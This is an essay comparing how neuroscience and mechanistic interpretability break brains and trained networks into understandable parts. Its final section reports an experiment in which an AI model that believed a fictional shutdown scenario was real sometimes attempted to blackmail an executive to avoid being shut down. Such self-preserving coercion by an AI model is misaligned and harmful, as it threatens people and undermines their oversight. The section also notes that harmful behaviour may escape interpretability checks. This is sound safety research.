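The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete diagram of their connections since 1986. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues tested how well this diagram predicts the flow of signals. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and watched which others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. Some neurons responded within a second although they had no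 direct connection from the activated neuron. Many of these responses weakened or disappeared in mutant worms that could not release certain chemical signals normally. A map of the measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring diagram did.

Wiring diagrams have done better in the fruit fly, at least for some circuits. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons, nearly the whole brain, using the same simple rule for each one: it adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. They took the connections from the wiring diagram and inferred from each neuron's chemistry whether it excites or inhibits others. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the model predicted which neurons would respond and which could make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on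 flies confirmed many of these predictions. But the behaviours they tested, feeding and grooming, involve fairly direct routes from the senses to the muscles. The model also left out neuromodulators, and its neurons were silent until stimulated.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system. They knew how the neurons were connected, but not how strongly each type affected the others or how quickly each type reacted. They assumed the circuit had evolved to detect movement, so they had a computer adjust these values until the model could estimate movement in films. The model's activity then agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies, which they had not used to adjust it. The task was manageable because the same types recur across the eye, so a few hundred unknown values were enough for tens of thousands of neurons.

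Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) used simulations to examine when this can work. They built pairs of networks with identical wiring but different neuron properties, and trained one to reproduce the other's activity. The wiring alone often left the activity largely undetermined, but recordings from a small fraction of the neurons could be enough to predict the rest. This helps to explain the difference between the worm and the fly. A wiring diagram is most useful when researchers also have a good idea of what the circuit does, or some recordings to narrow the possibilities. The neuron properties missing from the diagram also matter. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tested 100 versions of the lobster model and found that they tolerated changes to connections better than changes to the neurons themselves.

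Adding chemical signals to a wiring diagram can also reveal order. *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network* (Diao, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) maps where hormones and neuromodulators act in the network that makes a developing fly shed its old outer layer. The neurons they act on form a layered hierarchy. Investigators who looked only at synapses, the direct contacts between neurons, would have missed part of what makes this network understandable.

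### The Blue Brain reconstruction

The Blue Brain Project attempted composition on a much larger scale. In 2015, Henry Markram and colleagues published a digital reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. It had roughly 31,000 neurons of 207 types and 37 million synapses. Experimenters had not measured most of the connections, so the modellers estimated them from the neurons' shapes, the places where their branches came close together, and rules drawn from the few kinds of connection that experimenters had studied.

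The simulation reproduced several experimental findings that the modellers had not used to tune it. When they lowered calcium from a level typical of tissue in a dish to one closer to a living brain's, the neurons stopped firing together in waves and fired at different times. A person can follow the explanation, which is that less calcium makes connections less reliable, so one neuron's firing is less likely to spread to all its neighbours.

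The researchers had no comparable account of what the tissue does for the rat. The rat's whiskers send signals to this part of the cortex, but the reconstruction did not yield modules with known jobs that lead from a touch to a decision. Models of many parts predicted some behaviour of the whole, so the third premise held fairly well. The fourth premise did not hold, because the researchers had to experiment on the simulation, much as they would on the tissue, to explain any particular result.

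The choice of what to reconstruct also depended on a theory about modules. According to Schierwagen, the project was founded on the idea that the cortex repeats one standard circuit, the column, which carries out the same basic operation everywhere. If so, someone who understands one column already understands much of the cortex. Schierwagen objects that the cortex is less uniform than this and that anatomical columns need not match functional units. The reconstruction doesn't settle the question, because a simulation can be accurate for one piece of cortex whether or not the rest repeats it.

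### Entanglement, reuse and simplification

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa thinks it is a mistake to look for parts of the brain with their own functions. In *The Entangled Brain* (2022), he argues that brain areas affect one another so extensively that the units of behaviour are large networks, which overlap and change with the situation. The amygdala, for example, was long considered the brain's fear centre, but it also influences attention and contributes to judgements about what is worth pursuing. On this view, there is no good answer to the question of what the amygdala does on its own.

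Anatomy partly supports him. Nikola Markov and colleagues (2014) traced fibres between 29 areas of the monkey cortex and found about two-thirds of all possible connections, but the strongest had about 100,000 times as many fibres as the weakest. The number of connections makes the cortex look entangled, but the wide variation in their strength is compatible with near-decomposability. Neither measure is decisive, because a few fibres can have a large effect.

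Mechanists, philosophers who explain systems by their mechanisms, reply that nobody has to get the parts right at the start. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described decomposition and localisation as heuristics, useful procedures that can fail. Investigators guess that one part does one job, and when the guess is wrong, the way it fails helps them find a better division or add interactions they had left out. For instance, researchers first assigned vision to a single region at the back of the brain, and later divided it among dozens of areas with many connections in both directions. Pessoa's networks could be the next revision, as long as investigators can say what each member contributes.

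Schierwagen calls the value of this heuristic "rather dubious", because one function often involves many places and one place often has many functions. He also reports an argument for keeping it from the philosopher Barbara Von Eckardt. Several different sets of steps could produce the same ability, so people need evidence about the physical parts to find out which set the brain uses. That seems right, but it justifies looking for parts, not assuming that each step has its own place.

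In 2010, Michael Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-scanning experiments on 11 kinds of task, including vision, language and memory. He found that a typical large region of the cortex was active in nine of the 11 kinds. He concluded that brains reuse old circuits for new purposes and combine them in different ways. If he is right, labels such as "language area" are misleading.

However, a part that many tasks reuse can still be a module. Every game on the 6502 uses the adder, but the adder performs only one operation. A mechanist can therefore say that investigators had the wrong list of functions and should look for operations that many tasks share. Anderson considered this possibility in 2010 but later doubted that most regions perform a single operation. His data cannot settle the question, because each of his regions contained many millions of neurons, and two tasks could activate different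 neurons in the same region. Activity in a scan also does not prove that a region contributes to the task. Carl Craver proposed a stricter test in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part belongs to the mechanism for an ability if changing the part changes the ability and engaging the ability changes the part. MT passes this test for seeing movement. In Zatka-Haas and colleagues' experiment, the mouse's motor cortex met only the second condition.

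Mazviita Chirimuuta argues more generally in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) that neuroscientists simplify the brain because people could not otherwise deal with it. She also argues that a simple model's success doesn't show that the brain is simple in the same way. Experimenters help the model to succeed by keeping everything else constant. One of her examples is the reflex, which physiologists around 1900 treated as the nervous system's basic unit. Charles Sherrington, who did much to establish this view, called the simple reflex "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction", because no part of the nervous system reacts without affecting others.

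The brain-wide map gives her argument some support. The mice had their heads fixed and repeated one task hundreds of times, yet Meshulam and colleagues found that the task did not account for most of the brain's activity. If such an experiment shows a clear division of labour, that might be partly because the animal was free to do so little.

Bechtel and Craver can accept that every model leaves things out and that investigators choose what to leave out. They would add that the choice can turn out badly, as it did with the reflex, which physiologists gave up as a universal unit when it failed to explain more complex behaviour. This reply is convincing only if a revised model can fail too. If investigators respond to every failure by dividing the brain differently, and never count a failure against dividing it at all, they can't learn from the heuristic whether brains are modular. A fair test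 is to keep the division fixed and change the conditions. Zatka-Haas and colleagues' model of two areas on each side would pass a hard version of this test if it still predicted the effects of silencing in mice that were moving freely and choosing between things they had not encountered in training.

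## Trained neural networks: complete access without a designer's plan

Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study artificial neural networks cannot blame missing data when they fail to explain how a network works. Such a network consists of artificial neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and passes on a result called its activation. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps that reduce the network's errors. People choose the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, but not what any particular neuron will do.

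Anyone who has a network's weights can read every activation, repeat a run exactly and change any weight or activation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with the more limited access biologists have to a brain, yet calls mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic" because the field has many results but little agreement on basic concepts. The 6502 processor offers the same access, but people can also check their answers against its designer's plan.

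Methods borrowed from neuroscience seem to work better on trained networks than they did on the chip. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post about large language models (networks trained to predict the next piece of a text), offers a guess about why. Engineers deliberately made the chip's transistors independent of the games it would run, whereas training adjusts all of a network's weights together to fit its task, so activity inside the network is more likely to match something in the outside world. According to the post, researchers can find such matches and use them to steer a network, but can't explain its behaviour as fully as we can explain an engine.

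### A short recipe with a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that a trained network may have no short description. In less than 100 lines of code, a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. But training sets millions of weights, and nobody can say how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

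The argument is about whether a network can be reduced to a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go. Researchers have compressed networks that classify photographs, but had difficulty getting below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed networks were no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording think networks are hard to compress because the world contains facts that no rule generates. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and one in a famous song is red. A network that has learnt these facts must store them. By contrast, a few quantities can summarise a gas, because its molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past.

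Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people should try to understand a network's architecture, objective and learning rule, and that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns. They acknowledge that someone may still find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, and that if brains are strongly modular, they may be easier to understand than artificial networks.

Their argument limits how short a complete description can be, but a long description can still be well organised. A telephone directory can't be compressed much either, yet anyone can understand how it works, because it is an arbitrary list used according to a simple rule. Learned facts make a network harder to understand in this way only if they are mixed up with the machinery that uses them. The training recipe also leaves much unexplained, since someone who has only the code can build another network but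 can't predict which photographs this one will get wrong.

Some trained networks do have short descriptions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time and then suddenly handles new ones. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall at the same time. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that one such network, which had learnt to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, did so by treating the numbers as angles. Most of what a language model learns probably lacks the kind of compact solution that this task has.

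### Must a network have modules?

The LessWrong post *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* argues that networks must contain specialised modules that exchange messages in consistent formats. It compares two modules to a customer and a sculptor. The customer's order is useful only if it picks out one statue and means the same thing every time. If there are too many possible statues to give each one a number, the order has to describe the statue feature by feature, such as the number of figures and the expression on each face. Anyone who learns this format can read every order.

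The post therefore recommends studying interfaces first. Working out one format gives access to many messages, and changing a message should have fewer side effects than changing weights inside a module. According to the post, the modules probably include a store of knowledge about the world, a set of heuristics and a planner.

Specialised parts that cooperate probably do need a stable format, but the argument's claim that a network must have such parts rests largely on a comparison with software. One commenter, who had read the source code of the database program MySQL for five years, doubted the comparison. A central function in MySQL has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. Another commenter replied that the function is a small part of the program, and that its programmers had divided it into five labelled phases. This is a fair defence of MySQL, but programmers label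 phases because other people have to maintain the code, and ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being readable.

### Why neurons make poor modules

Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so they work poorly as parts, even though they are the obvious candidates. One suspected reason for the mixture is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of values across many neurons, and the directions overlap.

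Two neurons can hold three features in this way:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Poetry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A feature's reading is calculated by multiplying each neuron's value by the number in that feature's row and adding the results. If French is the only feature present, the readings are 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two, so counting only positive readings gives the right answer. A French poem sets the neurons to 0.5 and −0.87. The readings for French and poetry are then both about 0.5, so the answer is still right, though the signals are weaker. If all three features were present, the values would cancel and every reading would be 0. Such texts are rare, so using one fewer neuron causes few errors.

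Neuron 1 responds to all three features. Fixing it at 0 would remove French and weaken the other two by a quarter. Because the three features share the neuron, it is not a functional module and French is not a structural module.

More neurons leave much more room for features. Among 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 3 per cent. But these small overlaps add up, as the weak links between Simon's rooms did. If 100 unrelated features are active at once, their combined overlap with another feature is typically about 30 per cent of that feature's full strength.

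Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for structural modules in 2021, mostly in networks that classify images. They treated the size of each weight as the strength of a link. Many trained networks divided more cleanly into clusters than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions. Shlomi Hod, Filan and colleagues then tested whether the clusters had specific functions. They found groups of neurons that mattered to the network's performance or responded to similar inputs, which suggests some specialisation but doesn't establish a function for each cluster.

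Other studies, some of them much older, have examined what makes networks more modular. According to Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, training on several tasks does so, and so does a preference for short connections, as in simulated evolution. The review argues that modularity is fundamental to both brains and artificial intelligence. It defines a model as modular if its output can be written as

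f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x)),

where each m is a module and φ combines their results. By itself this excludes nothing, because one "module" could pass the input on unchanged and φ could do all the work. Salatiello adds that modules are typically specialised, interact sparsely and work largely on their own. Those are the conditions worth testing, and in language models researchers have mostly tested them on units other than neurons.

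### Attribution graphs

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and blocks of neurons process the information at each token separately.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced those blocks with parts that are easier to read. They trained a second network to reproduce what the blocks add to the residual stream, using up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of these features match something a person can name, and only a few are active at a time. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features are active per token for the small model and 235 for Haiku.

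Running the small model with these features in place of its own neurons directly tests composition. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Errors in one layer can grow in the next, so the substitute can fail even when most of its features are nearly right.

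To explain a single output, Ameisen and colleagues add whatever the features missed as error terms and keep the attention patterns fixed. The corrected model then matches the original exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right parts. To test the features, they suppress one and check whether the other features and the output change as predicted. The results generally agreed qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations.

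The result is an *attribution graph*, which shows how the active features affect one another and the output. For the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG", and the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that favour each letter. A full graph can have millions of links, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes. For another acronym, they report what this costs:

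| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The score is roughly the share of the important inputs that come from nodes in the graph rather than from unexplained errors. A graph cut down to 27 nodes is missing over 40 per cent of that share and is still too large for anyone to hold in mind at once. The researchers therefore group similar features and draw a simplified diagram, but they deliberately do not measure how complete it is.

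The graphs can still reveal unexpected methods, such as how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features track the approximate size of the sum, while others respond to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 and favour answers ending in 5. Together they lead to 95, without carrying digits as the 6502 does. Interventions confirmed that these paths are separable. An investigator searching for a row of one-bit adders would have missed them, so a catalogue of parts from engineering may be little help in understanding a trained network.

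The method's graphs show what information attention moved, but not why. The substitute model may also be simpler than the original. In one example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, but the main version of the method merged the repeated steps, so its graph could not show this. Each graph also covers only one prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold for every prompt, they found many strong links between features that are never active together, a side effect of superposition. They got a readable general diagram by restricting it to addition.

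The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have since replicated and extended the work. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also reproduced it on a small scale, but found hints that different substitutes divide the same computation into different parts. If so, some of the parts in a graph come from the method rather than the network, which casts doubt on the premise that investigators can find the right division.

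### Dividing the weights instead

Other researchers divide the weights rather than the activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that activation-based methods provide no standard way to divide a network, since one feature can split into several, and that training stores whatever mechanisms the network has in its weights. *Parameter decomposition* looks for components, each a set of changes to the weights, that add up to the original network. As few of these components as possible should matter for any one input.

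A network with two inputs, two outputs and four weights shows the idea. Its weights form a table that is the sum of two simpler ones:

| | Weights to output 1 | Weights to output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Component A | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Component B | 1 and −1 | −1 and 1 |

If the inputs are 1 and 1, both outputs are 4, and only component A contributes. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the outputs are 2 and −2, and only component B contributes. All four weights take part in both cases, so nobody could separate the mechanisms by sorting the weights into groups. The division also depends on the data. With inputs of 1 and 0, both components are needed, and if such inputs were common, A and B would no longer be a good choice.

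The first version of the method needed a lot of memory because every component was as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses much simpler components and trains a second model to estimate which of them matter for each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) presents a later version for language models.

The components add up to the network by design, so composition is easy. It is harder to establish that they are real parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that a network without distinct parts for different inputs could not be divided into functional units. But a search for components will always return some, just as a search for clusters finds some even in a random network. The components are evidence of modules only if few of them matter for each input, removing the others changes nothing, and the same method gives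 a clearly worse result on a network without modules. To understand the network, people also have to work out what each component does.

### Networks trained to be simple

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the training instead of taking apart an ordinary network. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

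They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted text equally well. Freezing only the circuit badly harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

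The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 links. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, while another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. With this description, a reader can explain the behaviour and predict what would happen if either neuron failed.

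Another circuit decides whether a list is nested inside another list, in which case two closing brackets are needed. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. We can therefore predict that the network will fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average 0.05, so the network would treat the nested list as a simple one. Gao and colleagues found this failure in the complete network. They also made the network treat a simple list as nested by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Dense networks of similar ability also failed on long lists.

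The researchers found parts, combined them and correctly predicted behaviour they had not seen, which is as close as anyone has come to repeating the 6502 student's achievement with a trained language model. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in a dense network.

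But this success covers only three circuits, which the researchers chose because they looked simple and interpreted by hand, spending about a day on each. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 links to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt they could have traced it without knowing the task in advance. Making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability, a much greater loss of efficiency than engineers usually accept for modularity. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

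They therefore tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one by training translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a readable model could help people understand one they actually use.

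### A shared format without separate modules

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested the LessWrong argument about interfaces most directly, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token in a model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, now or later, on average over 1,000 texts. When applied to a model's middle layers, the lens gives a list of words that often name something the model has computed but not written.

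For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears on the list. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

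Different parts of the model can also use the same internal representation. If the researchers replace "France" with "China", the model gives China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. A consistent internal format should allow this, but only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded across 16 types of question, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps of countries worked best, and swaps of number words worked poorly.

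The interface is small: typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Yet when Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest at each token over a wide band of layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while its scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions barely changed.

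Much of the model's work bypasses this shared workspace. Given a passage in Spanish, the model has "Spanish" on its list whatever the task. When the model is asked to name a famous author in that language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it is asked to continue the passage, it still writes fluent Spanish after the same swap. As in the mouse brain, a signal can be present without being used for the task.

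Gurnee and colleagues compare the workspace to a theory of the human brain in which many specialised, encapsulated processors share information through a common channel. They say they have no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules outside the workspace, so the LessWrong post may be right about formats but wrong about what lies on either side of them. A person can use the list of words to predict the effect of some changes, but not everything the model will do, and most of the activity remains undescribed. The lens also finds only concepts that a single token can express.

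### Is full reverse engineering a mistake?

In *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or living organisms, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. In their view, an explanation of a terabyte-sized model that is short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of what the model does. They recommend working from the top down, starting with how the network as a whole represents something and how that affects its behaviour.

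The objection is strong against trying to explain everything, because attribution graphs lose much of their content before they become readable, and the simplest circuits come from networks that nobody would use for real work. It is weaker against looking for mechanisms at all, since the bracket circuit revealed a fault that also exists in ordinary networks. The two approaches are also closer than the title suggests. The workspace study starts from high-level concepts, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott advise, and then intervenes to find out what uses them.

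Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". But they would like to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for circuits that recur. If the same circuit designs appear in sparse and dense networks of every size, researchers would have a list of parts to search for, as chip engineers do and biologists do not.

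Their other proposal is "seeking to understand less". Researchers could train a sparse model to mirror a capable one only on an important subject, such as deception, and leave the rest unexplained. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further, announcing that their team had moved from complete reverse engineering to methods that make measurable progress on particular safety problems.

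In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found one cause of a model's good behaviour without tracing the circuit that produced it. Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant in an invented scenario, reading emails that revealed an executive's affair and his plan to shut the assistant down. As it read them, "fake" and "fictional" appeared on its list of words, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

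Partial methods are less useful for ruling something out. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the workspace, as continuing a Spanish text does. If researchers find "fake" on the list and removing it changes the behaviour, they have good evidence that the model treated the scenario as artificial. If they find no such word, they can rule this out only if they also know that no other part of the network carries the same information.
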